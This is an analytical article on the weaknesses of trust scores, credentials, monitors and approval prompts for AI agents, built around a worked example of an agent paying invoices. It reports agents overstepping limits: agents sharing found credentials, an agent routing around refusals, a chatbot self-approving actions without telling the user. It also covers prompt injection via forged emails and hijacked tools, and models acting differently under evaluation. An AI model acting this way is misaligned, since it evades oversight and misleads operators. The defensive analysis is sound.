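# Known limitations of trust and constraint mechanisms for autonomous AI agents

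## How trust and constraints govern an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools with little or no human approval of each step. Unlike a chatbot, which only writes answers, an agent can send an email, change a file or make a payment. Most agents today combine a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) with tools, stored data and standing instructions. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that configures and runs it. The relying party, which may also be the operator, is whoever must decide whether to give the agent access, money or a task.

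Researchers define AI agents differently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, included only systems that could work with little supervision, chain at least three tool calls towards a general goal, change things outside the conversation, and adapt to new tasks. An agent that only pays invoices would fail the last test, even though it could lose its operator a lot of money.

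Suppose a firm uses such an agent to pay about 400 supplier invoices a month, or 20 per working day. Each is at most €500, so the agent can pay out up to €10,000 a day and €200,000 a month. Two kinds of mechanism can give the firm reason to allow this. A trust mechanism sets an agent's authority according to evidence about it, such as credentials, test results or past conduct. A constraint mechanism limits what the agent can do, regardless of how much anyone trusts it, through permissions, spending caps or blocked actions. Employers use both when they check a new bookkeeper's references and also set a signing limit.

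Official advice is cautious about how far either should extend. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad access. A single €500 payment may count as low-risk, but €10,000 a day in payments that nobody reviews is harder to classify.

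### Why a person cannot approve every action

The simplest safeguard is to have a human approve an agent's actions first, and most products still do this. In most of the 15 production systems with approval prompts in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), each prompt covers a single command or tool call. This works when there are few calls. But one user may come to have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day, and people who face that many prompts start approving them by reflex. As *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out, more frequent prompts can therefore make a system less secure.

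The best measurement of reflexive approval comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the results and used them to justify replacing permission prompts with its own automated reviewer. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, swap one prompt for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working on code that was not theirs, so they had less to lose than real users. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline, because the stakes stayed the same throughout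 the session.

Evidence from outside the company supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of what agents do to stored files, links 105 of 290 incident reports to user review. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

The number of prompts the firm's clerk must answer depends on what counts as an action. If paying one invoice takes ten tool calls, which is a reasonable assumption, approving each call means 200 prompts a day, and the clerk reaches the 50-prompt mark with the fifth invoice. Approving each payment means only 20 prompts, which a clerk can manage. However, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. "Pay €480 to this supplier" looks the same whether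 or not somebody changed the supplier's account number last night. To find out, the clerk must check the order and the supplier file, which is most of the work the firm bought the agent to avoid.

Human judgement can still be useful. In the same Anthropic data, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. People seem to read more carefully when a question is worth their attention. An operator would therefore want to ask them only a few such questions, and needs another way to decide the rest.

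### A trust mechanism in four steps

The relying party begins by identifying the agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on payments between agents, argues that a bare name or wallet address is inadequate and that an identity should tie together the operator, the service address, the model or software version, the authority to spend, the permitted tasks and the evidence of past behaviour. The usual tool is a credential, a signed statement by some party about the agent, such as who operates it. Such statements are still rare. Among their 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found one, ChatGPT Agent, that signs its web requests so that a website can verify their origin. Six others look to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser.

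The next step is to collect evidence. Some of it exists before the agent does any work: test results, a system card (a developer's published account of a system's tests, risks and limits), or a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). This evidence is also scarce. Only four of the 30 agents in the index had a system card for the agent itself rather than the model inside it, and 23 had no public information on third-party testing. Other evidence accumulates with use, in the operator's own logs or in a shared registry. ERC-8004, a protocol for the Ethereum blockchain, provides separate registries for agents' identities, client feedback and checks by validators. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the protocol also scales the evidence to the value at risk: client feedback may be enough for a low-value task, while a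 high-value one calls for something like repeating the computation, backed by a deposit that the checker can lose.

The mechanism then turns the evidence into a score or grade. If the evidence is reports of an agent's past conduct, the result is called a reputation score. For example, the open-source package in Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) keeps a score from 0 to 1000 for each agent and raises or lowers it based on the agent's behaviour.

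Finally, the score determines what an agent may do. Under Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide*, an agent scoring between 500 and 699 typically gets read access and may make non-sensitive changes. One between 700 and 899 may also write to sensitive data, and one at 900 or above has full access and may delegate to other agents. A newly registered agent starts in the 500–699 band, in the middle of the scale, even though it has no history. The period in which an agent has too little history for its score to be meaningful is called cold start.

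### A constraint mechanism in four steps

A constraint mechanism starts from a stated rule, such as "pay only genuine invoices, and never more than €500". A specification is a statement of the desired behaviour that is precise enough to check a system against. This rule is not yet a specification, because "genuine" is not precise.

The operator then writes the rule as a policy that a machine can check. Microsoft's (2026) example for developers declares an action called transfer_funds with a maximum amount of 1,000. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 systems for setting an agent's permissions and found six that accept rules in ordinary language instead of code and five that predict the policy from context without asking the user for one. This saves effort, but the policy in force may differ from the one the user had in mind.

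A monitor is a program that enforces the policy by checking each action before it takes effect and allowing or blocking it. Some monitors apply fixed rules and always give the same answer for the same action. Others use a second language model, which can handle unforeseen cases but can also misjudge them. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a specification, could in principle show that a monitor enforces the policy correctly, but none of the 21 systems came with such a proof for its enforcement.

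When an action fails the check, the mechanism blocks it or escalates it to a person. A common order, set out in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), is to apply absolute prohibitions first, then allow low-risk actions, and send the rest to a person. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a blocked agent receives the reason and may look for a safer route. A person takes over after three refusals in a row or 20 in total, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The search for another route can worry users. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, watched the agent carry on by a different approach, and could no longer tell whether it was respecting the boundary.

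The two mechanisms often share components. Microsoft's toolkit, for example, has a setting that allows an unplanned action but lowers the agent's trust score. Commercial products are cruder. When Michael and Roesner tried five of them in May and June 2026, users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer whose workings they couldn't see and which they couldn't fully control. When set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user.

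### One payment, step by step

An agent receives an invoice for €480 by email and prepares to pay it. The firm's payment system first checks the agent's identity and finds that its credential is valid. But the operator may have replaced the underlying model since the credential was issued, in which case the agent's good record belongs to a configuration that no longer exists.

The record shows about 2,400 payments over six months with no complaints, but a fraudulent invoice that nobody noticed is recorded as a success. If the firm relies on outside ratings, one party may have posed as many to outvote or out-rate honest participants (a Sybil attack), or the agent's operator may have dropped an identity with a bad record and returned under a new one (whitewashing). The mechanism uses all this information to compute a score of, say, 720. Thousands of routine payments can raise the score without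 showing how the agent handles an unusual one. Because the score is above the threshold of 700, the agent is allowed to pay up to €500, although the firm may not know what rate of loss corresponds to a score of 700.

Someone at the firm has to think of each constraint beforehand, and people forget rules that seem too obvious to state. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relayed a news report about an AI assistant that, when asked to book gym classes, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. The firm's policy checks that the amount is at most €500, that the supplier is on the approved list and that the order number exists. It does not check whether the goods arrived, and an invoice for €900 passes if it is split into two of €450.

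The monitor may find nothing wrong with a payment that is part of a fraud. An hour earlier, the agent may have followed instructions in a forged email and used another tool to change the supplier's bank details. If no rule covers that tool, the permitted payment completes the fraud. The six agencies describe a similar failure in a hypothetical procurement agent whose permissions the organisation examined only at initial deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made every entry. Escalation would help, but the monitor has no reason to escalate a payment that looks legitimate. If it escalates too readily, the clerk goes back to routinely clicking "approve".

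The firm therefore has to decide what a record attaches to, how to start without one, whether to believe a score, what its rules and any proofs about them cover, how much to log, and how to document what remains unsolved.

### Three kinds of limitation

How an operator should respond to a weakness depends on the kind of weakness. Some are defects in a single implementation. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The flaw has since been patched. For a defect like this, the operator needs to know which version has it and whether a fix exists.

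Other weaknesses are trade-offs, where reducing one kind of error increases another. Anthropic published figures for one in Claude Code. A fast filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of "overeager" ones, meaning actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Adding a slower second check cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The sample included only 52 overeager actions, and all the figures come from programming. If the rates for harmless actions carried over to 400 legitimate invoices a month, the fast filter alone would wrongly hold up 34 suppliers. Adding the second check would reduce that to one or two but let more bad payments through. A better classifier would make this trade-off less severe but would not remove it.

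The last kind is a result proved for a whole class of mechanisms. A monitor that can only watch actions and stop them cannot enforce the rule that every valid invoice eventually gets paid, because an unpaid invoice could still be paid later. Improving the monitor's engineering will not help, so the firm must change the rule or use a mechanism outside the class, such as one that can make the payment itself.

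A weakness that nobody has yet fixed may still be fixable. None of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's survey combined low effort for users, formally grounded rules and enforcement that gives the same answer every time, but they think such a system is technically achievable. Conversely, fixing a weakness in one product can leave it in others. EchoLeak was a case of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The fix to Copilot does not protect an invoice agent that reads its suppliers' emails.

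## Deciding what an agent's record attaches to

After six months, the invoice agent has a record of about 2,400 payments. With a human bookkeeper, the firm would know that the record belonged to the same person who will make next month's payments. An agent, however, can keep its name while almost everything behind that name changes.

### What can change under one name

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) adopts a division of an agent into six parts: the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its answers), the orchestration code that runs the steps, the external memory, the prompt, the tools with their permissions, and the context of the current task. Any of these can be replaced separately. The model's provider may retire a version. A contractor may reword the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every task. A software update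 may add a tool that edits supplier records, and any email the agent reads may add to its memory. The operator can also change, if the firm outsources its accounts department.

An agent can change in ways that are hard to notice. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking? (2026)* describes an agent in everyday use that lost its assigned identity when the software resumed an old session. The agent fell back on the underlying model's default, "I'm Claude, an AI assistant", and ignored the user after short idle periods. Its persona file was still in place, so an operator who tracked only the model and prompt versions would probably have seen nothing wrong.

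Researchers disagree about which part of a system is the agent. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents (2026)* defines it as the lasting identity, memory and code, and switching to a new model can count as a migration if someone with authority approves the successor. *Identity Is More Than Recall (2026)* takes a similar approach with a benchmark that checks whether a deployed agent keeps to an explicit identity contract through authorised changes. According to *Synergy (2026)*, a lasting identity is useful in practice because it lets others delegate based on an agent's track record instead of its claims about itself.

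This view suits some purposes better than others. If a supplier disputes a payment from March, the firm needs the files and unfinished work that carried over, whichever model is running now. If the firm wants to know whether the next payment will be correct, those files matter only to the extent that they lead to the same decisions.

### Which payments still count after a model update

The firm might move the agent to a new model but keep its prompt, memory and rules. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of change in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They gave three freely downloadable models the same persona, memory and rules, then tested each on 96 multiple-choice problems from 12 regulated fields. In most of the problems, somebody claimed urgency, invoked their authority or argued that the rule did not apply. A follow-up message always challenged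 the model's first choice. They ran every problem five times per model in each of four set-ups, for a total of 5,760 runs. One set-up repeated the original in a fresh session to measure how much decisions vary when nothing has changed.

After the challenge, Gemma4-31B chose a compliant option 97.1% of the time, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 94.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash 93.8%. Replacing Gemma with GLM therefore lowered compliance by 3.3 percentage points and more than doubled the violation rate, from 2.9% to 6.2%. Replacing Gemma with DeepSeek lowered compliance by 2.5 points, but this result is fragile because its confidence interval starts at 0.1 and the researchers did not correct for making several comparisons. Exchanging GLM and DeepSeek made no measurable difference.

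If we assume that 20 of the firm's 400 monthly invoices came with this kind of pressure, a Gemma-like agent would break a rule about 7 times a year and a GLM-like one about 15 times. At €500 a payment, the difference is up to €4,000 a year. Real rates could be quite different, since the benchmark used multiple-choice questions and no money was at stake.

Asking the new model whether it will follow the rules would not help, because all three models said in every run that they were strongly or absolutely committed to complying. The firm also cannot assume that the old persona and memory will improve a new model's compliance. They raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no significant effect on the other two models. A note assuring the model that its identity and values had survived the update had no significant effect on any of the three.

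How much an old payment decision still counts as evidence depends on what it tested. Every payment that stayed within the €500 cap is evidence about the payment software, which the update did not change, so it counts as much as before. When the agent held back a payment because a supplier's bank details had changed, it relied on the old model's judgement, so that evidence now counts for less. The firm most wants to know about cases of this second kind, and it has few of them.

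Engineers who assess self-driving cars have tried to calculate how much less such evidence should count. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) object to the usual practice of either keeping all the old evidence or discarding it. In their example, a car has driven through winter without a failure and will now drive in summer. An assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and also states some prior confidence that the car is safe in each season. The method then finds the lowest confidence in the car's summer safety that is consistent with those statements and the driving record. With these figures, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the assessor's initial judgements limit how much it can contribute.

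This calculation covers a change of surroundings but not software updates, which are left for future work. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing (2020)* applies similar reasoning to a new version of a car. With 99% confidence that the new version is no worse, the old version's miles are enough by themselves to support a range of claims. But for the very demanding claim that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, the new version needs 170 million miles of testing, far more than the old version would have needed.

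Nobody has shown that the winter-to-summer exchange rate holds for invoices. If it did, 1,000 old payments (50 working days' worth) would save the firm six working days of monitoring the new model. The firm would also need a reason to believe that the new model is no worse than the old one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems (2026)* gives a typical argument that the new version is safe because earlier versions ran safely for over a year and the new one matches or beats them on safety benchmarks. That argument depends on how well the benchmarks cover what the agent will meet in use.

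A better test is for the firm to replay old invoices from its archive, mainly the difficult ones, with payments switched off, and compare the two models' decisions. Running the old model twice would show how much difference to expect by chance. Old payments can be useful as test cases even if they no longer count as part of the track record.

### The case against reputation for agents

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek think the problem is more fundamental than version changes. They describe reputation as a feedback loop. An agent acts, and other people observe and judge its behaviour, then reward or punish it. Their judgements accumulate in a record attached to the agent's identity. If the record is good, people trust the agent with more tasks, which produce more behaviour to judge. An Uber driver with poor ratings, for example, loses passengers and eventually the account, and other drivers who see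 this have a reason to behave better.

Hu and colleagues cite a result by Nowak and Sigmund that cooperation between strangers lasts only if *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the probability of knowing the other party's reputation, *c* is the cost of helping and *b* is the benefit to the person helped. If help costs €1 and is worth €4, people must know the other party's reputation more than a quarter of the time. Having a record that describes an agent's configuration from last month arguably does not count as knowing the agent's reputation.

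They draw on work in biology, economics and computer science to derive eight conditions that the loop needs, and argue that language-model agents meet none of them.

| Condition | What it requires | Why agents fail it, according to Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The rated party stays the same | The name stays while the parts change |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Behaviour shifts with prompts, updates and ordinary use |
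| Iteration | The same parties meet repeatedly | A different configuration may appear next time |
| Memory | The rated party and the community both keep records | Operators can wipe an agent's memory and attackers can plant false entries |
| Observability | Others can see the conduct or get reliable reports of it | A model may behave differently when it is under evaluation |
| Sanction sensitivity | A bad reputation hurts | Punishment leaves the model's weights unchanged |
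| Costly identity | Starting again is expensive | A fresh copy costs almost nothing |
| Social learning | Others learn from a punishment | Each agent works in its own context and does not see what happens to others |

They trace these failures to four properties of agents. First, an agent is an assembly of replaceable parts with no fixed boundary. Second, its character is fluid. In one study they cite, assigning a model a different persona made its output up to six times as toxic. Third, its memory is detachable, so a lesson lasts only as long as the text that records it. They imagine an agent that writes contrite sentences about its punishment in a "virtual jail", then loses the lesson when its context resets. Fourth, anyone with access can copy or replace an agent.

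These properties allow three kinds of reputation laundering. An operator can earn a good record with an expensive model and then quietly substitute a cheap one. It can also abandon an identity with a bad record and start again under a new one. An attacker can clone a trusted agent, modify the clone and benefit from its resemblance to the original. A good reputation can also make an attack worse, because someone who hijacks a trusted agent through prompt injection gains all the access the agent had earned.

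The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory. Courts have never settled whether the whole person is responsible or only the personality state that acted. Hu and colleagues compare a reputation score for an agent to a credit score for someone with the disorder. In response to the charge that this trivialises patients' suffering, they say they are comparing only the problem of accountability. Their argument would be just as strong without the comparison.

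They also argue against expecting the problem to fade as models improve. Better training may make an agent's character more stable, they say, but only in one configuration, which an operator can still replace. Models that learn continually might remember their punishments, but their behaviour would also keep changing. People change too, but nobody can copy a person, restore them to an earlier state or secretly replace them with someone else.

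The weak point is the claim that all eight conditions are necessary. They are necessary for a reputation that disciplines the agent, but a record used only to forecast behaviour needs just a stable subject, some continuity of behaviour and reliable observation. A factory keeps failure records for its pumps for this purpose, although the records have no effect on how the pumps behave. Hu and colleagues recognise this use but reply that changing configurations spoil the forecast so badly that reputation becomes "meaningless". The experiment by Kang and colleagues suggests a milder problem. One model's compliance rate predicted another's to within about three points, although the violation rate could still double. A firm can also keep its forecast useful by changing the agent less often, as far as its suppliers allow.

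### Attaching the record to the operator

Reputation could instead attach to the operator. A company keeps its legal identity when it changes its software. It also keeps a record of its losses and loses money when customers leave. Other companies can learn from its punishment, and founding a new company costs more than starting a new agent. By this count, attaching reputation to the operator restores six of the eight conditions. It does not restore behavioural continuity or observability, the two most needed to predict the agent's conduct.

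Hu and colleagues accept part of this. Critics point out that corporations have reputations without having bodies, and Hu and colleagues reply that a corporation's reputation works because shareholders, managers and employees bear the consequences. They answer the comparison with online marketplaces by saying that manufacturers are liable for defects and that their products do not change silently after the sale. Both answers imply that reputation can govern an agent if the people responsible for it bear the consequences of what it does.

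They object that such people will become harder to find. Most of today's agents are at a first stage, where each has an identifiable operator. At the next stage, agents delegate to other agents, and the person who nominally answers for the outcome may have had little control over it. At the last stage there is nobody to punish, as with an abandoned agent that still runs or one that pays for its own computing. They say the web is moving in this direction and cite early examples on blockchains, but they do not measure how common such agents are. They also discuss a proposal by Arbel and colleagues for "algorithmic corporations", which AI systems would run and humans would own, so that there is always a responsible owner. The invoice agent is still at the first stage, because the firm runs it and can be sued.

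An operator's record is valuable to outsiders. A bank that deals with a firm's agent knows whom to claim from and can expect the firm to be careful. But a careful firm can still install a worse model in good faith, or its provider can update the model without telling the firm. Most products in the AI Agent Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a single update could affect the agents of many reputable operators at once.

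The firm needs a forecast of the agent's behaviour, which only a record of the current configuration can provide. It gains nothing from rating the operator, because it is the operator and already has every incentive to avoid the losses it bears.

### Why one party can pose as many

Rating operators also requires telling them apart, which is difficult when they are strangers on a network. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), proved that without a central authority to certify identities, one party can always present itself as several, except under conditions that no large network can meet. His model favours the defender by assuming that every message between honest participants arrives and that attackers cannot break the encryption. A participant can check that two identities belong to different parties either by testing them directly or by relying on identities it has already accepted to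 vouch for new ones.

A direct test gives each identity a task that one party could not do twice at once, such as solving a computing puzzle within a time limit. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest participant can solve ten puzzles and pass as ten parties. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same machine for each and create any number of false identities.

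Vouching has similar weaknesses. If each newcomer needs five participants to vouch for it, five colluding parties can vouch for as many invented newcomers as they like. Even a single attacker with minimal resources can exploit the system if the honest participants test newcomers at different times. The attacker presents a different identity to each group of five, and each group vouches for the one it saw. With 100 honest participants, the attacker can get 20 identities accepted.

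A system could prevent this if all participants had nearly equal resources, they all tested every identity at the same moment, and the system required more vouchers than there were dishonest parties in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic at scale. Hu and colleagues cite a related proof by Cheng and Friedman that no reputation formula treating all identities alike can be both informative and immune to the attack.

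Neither result affects the firm's own log of 2,400 payments, because it contains no ratings from strangers. The results do matter when the firm consults a public registry of ratings, where it needs an authority to certify who the raters are. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* observes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each party receives only one identity. In practice, this requires a manual or in-person check, and the authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

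Agent credentials alone do not solve this. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), a security vendor's proposal that is not an internet standard, requires two copies of the same agent running at once to have separate identities. This helps investigators tell which copy did what, but an operator with 100 copies then holds 100 genuine credentials. A registry that counts each credential as an independent reviewer would give that operator 100 votes. It should instead count operators and check whether several of them have the same owner.

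### What credentials and attestation establish

Sharif's "agent passport" is a credential that lists the agent's name, software version and public key, the person or organisation it acts for, its trust level, and its dates of issue and expiry. It can also list the agent's capabilities, and the issuer signs all of it. A bank that checks the passport learns that a known issuer made these statements and that the agent's message came from someone holding the matching private key. "Know Your Agent" checks, modelled on banks' "Know Your Customer" checks, also aim to establish who is behind an agent.

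An agent may use a valid credential without being authorized to. When OpenAI agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations, they found working credentials and shared the access among themselves, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*.

Software attestation goes further than a name and a version number by providing a signed statement that the agent's code matches a known version. The statement usually relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. If the attestation also covers the model and the prompt, it can expose an operator who has quietly substituted something cheaper. However, a firm that rents a closed model over the internet never receives the weights, so it cannot fingerprint them itself. Sharif also warns that a malicious operator can put a valid signature on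 a false statement.

Even a truthful attestation does not show whether the agent behaves well. An agent that accepts forged invoices still passes if it exactly matches the version on file. The highest of Sharif's five trust levels requires a manual security audit, but none requires a record of good conduct. The proposal treats past behaviour as a separate input to the decision to trust an agent.

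Credentials can also become outdated while still valid. The Kantara Initiative, a non-profit that works on digital identity standards, calls one version of this "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities evolve while its trust and authorisation levels stay the same, according to Biometric Update. (Kang and colleagues use the same phrase for a change in behaviour after a model swap.) If an update gives the invoice agent a tool for editing suppliers' bank details, its credential may still describe an agent that only makes small payments.

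Kantara Initiative's *The Digital Identity Risk Universe* (2026) attributes drift to changes in an agent's model, memory, tools or access rights. A group of identity specialists compiled this draft list of risks in early 2026. They did not measure how often drift occurs or rank it against other risks, so the list points to a gap in existing identity systems without showing how much damage the gap does.

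Hu and colleagues propose to close the gap with configuration binding, which ties an agent's identity cryptographically to its model, prompt, tools and memory. Any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. The operator could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the configuration is unchanged without revealing it. Binding is part of a larger shift from punishing agents afterwards to limiting them in advance, with monitors that restrict or stop an agent when it departs from its declared behaviour. Hu and colleagues want constraints strong enough that an agent's trustworthiness no longer matters.

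Constraints avoid the hardest parts of the identity problem, since a €500 cap works the same way whichever model is behind the agent. But to choose between a €500 cap and a €5,000 cap, the firm still needs an estimate of how often the agent goes wrong. The proposal also still relies on reputation, in the form of a score that resets with each new configuration.

Hu and colleagues leave open how large a change should trigger a reset. If the invoice agent's memory counts as part of its configuration and every invoice adds a note to it, the record resets 20 times a day and never grows. If memory does not count, an attacker can plant a false bank account there without affecting the score. The firm could treat routine notes and supplier bank details differently, but someone would have to decide which entries matter and could get it wrong. A new model is an easier case, but resetting the record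 then would leave the agent with no history when the firm most needs one.

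## Setting authority for an agent with no history

An agent may lack a history because it is new, because its operator changed the model and reset the record, or because its operator dropped an earlier name that had a bad record. A relying party who sees only a fresh identifier cannot tell which. Cold start is therefore partly a strategic problem, because treating newcomers well gives cheats a reason to keep taking new identifiers.

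The lack of history is also a statistical problem, even if everyone is honest. An agent that has made 20 correct payments might go wrong once in 10,000 payments or once in 20. The firm faces only this problem with its own invoice agent, because it knows the agent's record. If it hired an agent from a stranger on an online marketplace, the stranger might also be hiding a bad record.

### Why newcomers have to pay dues

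*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models the strategic problem as a repeated game. In each period, players meet in random pairs and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1, and if both cheat, each gets nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. After each period, a fixed share of the players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can see the past moves made under each name, but a player can take a new name at any time for free.

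If names were permanent, cooperation would be easy to sustain. Everyone would cooperate except against a player who had broken this rule in the previous period. A player who cheated would then gain 1 now and lose 2 in the next period.

When players can freely change names, a cheater can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence, but that works only until somebody makes a mistake, which happens in almost every period in a large population. In online backgammon, for example, a lost connection can look like bad sportsmanship.

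A convention that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues" can survive such mistakes. Veterans cooperate with each other but cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers accept this. A veteran who cheats another veteran must take a new name and pay dues again.

The dues have to cancel the gain from cheating. Suppose 10% of players leave each period, the population is large and mistakes are rare. A player who cheats gains 1 and has a 90% chance of still being in the game next period, as a newcomer. If veterans are collecting dues in that period, the player loses 2 when paired with a veteran (90% of the time) and 1 when paired with another newcomer, because a veteran could have collected dues from that newcomer. The average loss is 1.9, so if *q* is the share of periods in which veterans collect dues, cheating stops being profitable when 0.9 × 1.9 × *q* = 1, which makes *q* about 58%.

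This convention lowers the average payoff per period from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each period. The loss is about 5% when α is 10% and about 14% when α is 25%. If every model update makes an agent a newcomer again, turnover in a market for agents is probably closer to 25% than to 10%.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does substantially better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Veterans must do enough better than newcomers to make changing names unattractive, and the most efficient way to create that gap is to transfer value from newcomers to veterans. Punishing newcomers only after a period in which somebody cheated would be fairer, but in a large population somebody nearly always has.

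The proof also implies that starting newcomers on low-stakes work is less efficient than dues, because nobody receives the value newcomers give up by doing that work. However, the players in this model differ only in what they choose to do, so the model does not account for the benefit of a slow start in revealing an agent's ability.

Real markets have developed similar customs. On eBay, sellers might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but ship to established buyers at once. When strangers traded cards for the game *Magic*, the trader without a reputation had to send first.

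Fixed dues may be too weak for AI agents. In the game, cheating always gains 1, but *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that an agent with a better reputation gets to handle more money. If the limit on each payment rises from €500 to €5,000, the gain from cheating once and disappearing rises too, and the dues on the next identity would have to rise with it.

### Identifiers that a person can obtain only once

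An entry fee is a more direct form of dues, but it works badly when some players are much richer than others. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, a wealthy player cares about money only a hundredth as much as a poor one. With 10% turnover, the fee must be at least 111 units to deter the wealthy player from cheating. A poor player can expect to earn at most 10 units over a lifetime in the game, so won't join.

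Their preferred remedy is an identifier that each person can obtain only once in a given "social arena", such as an auction site. Ordinary names remain available, but everyone distrusts them, so an honest player has no reason to use one. The remedy restores full cooperation, apart from mistakes, and does not exclude players with little money.

The scheme can also protect privacy. A player writes a new identifier on a letter, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside. An intermediary checks that the player has not applied before and signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The player can then prove that the identifier is genuine, but the intermediary does not know which identifier belongs to whom. Cryptographic "blind signatures" do the same electronically.

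The intermediary still needs a reliable way to recognise each applicant, and people could apply using their friends' identities. In a larger arena, a bad record is visible across more of its owner's activities, but so is information that the owner might prefer to keep separate.

Agents are so easy to copy that the identifier would have to belong to the operator. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes such a link, which would visibly bind every agent to a human principal.

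### How many correct payments support a claim

Let *p* be the probability that the agent makes a wrong payment. If payments are independent and *p* never changes, the probability of *n* correct payments in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose the firm wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that *p* is below 1 in 10,000. It needs a run of correct payments so long that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or more would achieve it at most 5% of the time:

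(1 − 0.0001)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956.

At 400 payments a month, this takes about six years and three months. If the agent makes one wrong payment, the firm needs about 47,400 payments in total, which would take nearly ten years.

| Claim about the failure rate | Correct payments needed | Time at 400 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 working days |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 7.5 months |
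| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 6 years 3 months |

If all 2,400 payments in the firm's six-month record were correct, they would support a claimed failure rate of about 1 in 800. At that rate the agent would make six wrong payments a year and lose at most €3,000, which the firm might accept. Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would leave a 38% chance of at least one wrong payment in a year.

All these figures assume that the firm notices every wrong payment. They also depend on three assumptions that agents tend to violate.

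The formula assumes the payments are independent. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) observes that an agent's repeated actions on the same resource are correlated, so the formula gives only a minimum. If the 400 invoices come from 40 suppliers and the agent treats each supplier's invoices alike, a month provides closer to 40 independent observations than 400. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that each step within a single task also depends on what came before.

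The agent must also stay the same, but its provider will almost certainly replace the model within six years, which makes much of the earlier record weaker evidence.

Finally, conditions must not change. The firm will take on new suppliers, and fraudsters will learn which forgeries work. The firm may also change the conditions itself if it stops reviewing payments because the agent has a good record, since that record shows only how the agent performed under review.

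### How much the starting assumption matters

A relying party can also begin with an opinion about the agent and revise it as evidence arrives. A common method represents the opinion with a Beta distribution, as if the relying party had already seen *a* wrong payments and *b* correct ones. After *n* real payments without an error, the expected failure rate is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). The table shows the expected number of wrong payments per 10,000 under three starting assumptions.

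| Imaginary payments at the start | At the start | After 20 correct (1 day) | After 400 correct (1 month) | After 2,400 correct (6 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wrong, 1 correct | 5,000 | 455 | 25 | 4.2 |
| 1 wrong, 99 correct | 100 | 83 | 20 | 4.0 |
| 1 wrong, 999 correct | 10 | 9.8 | 7.1 | 2.9 |

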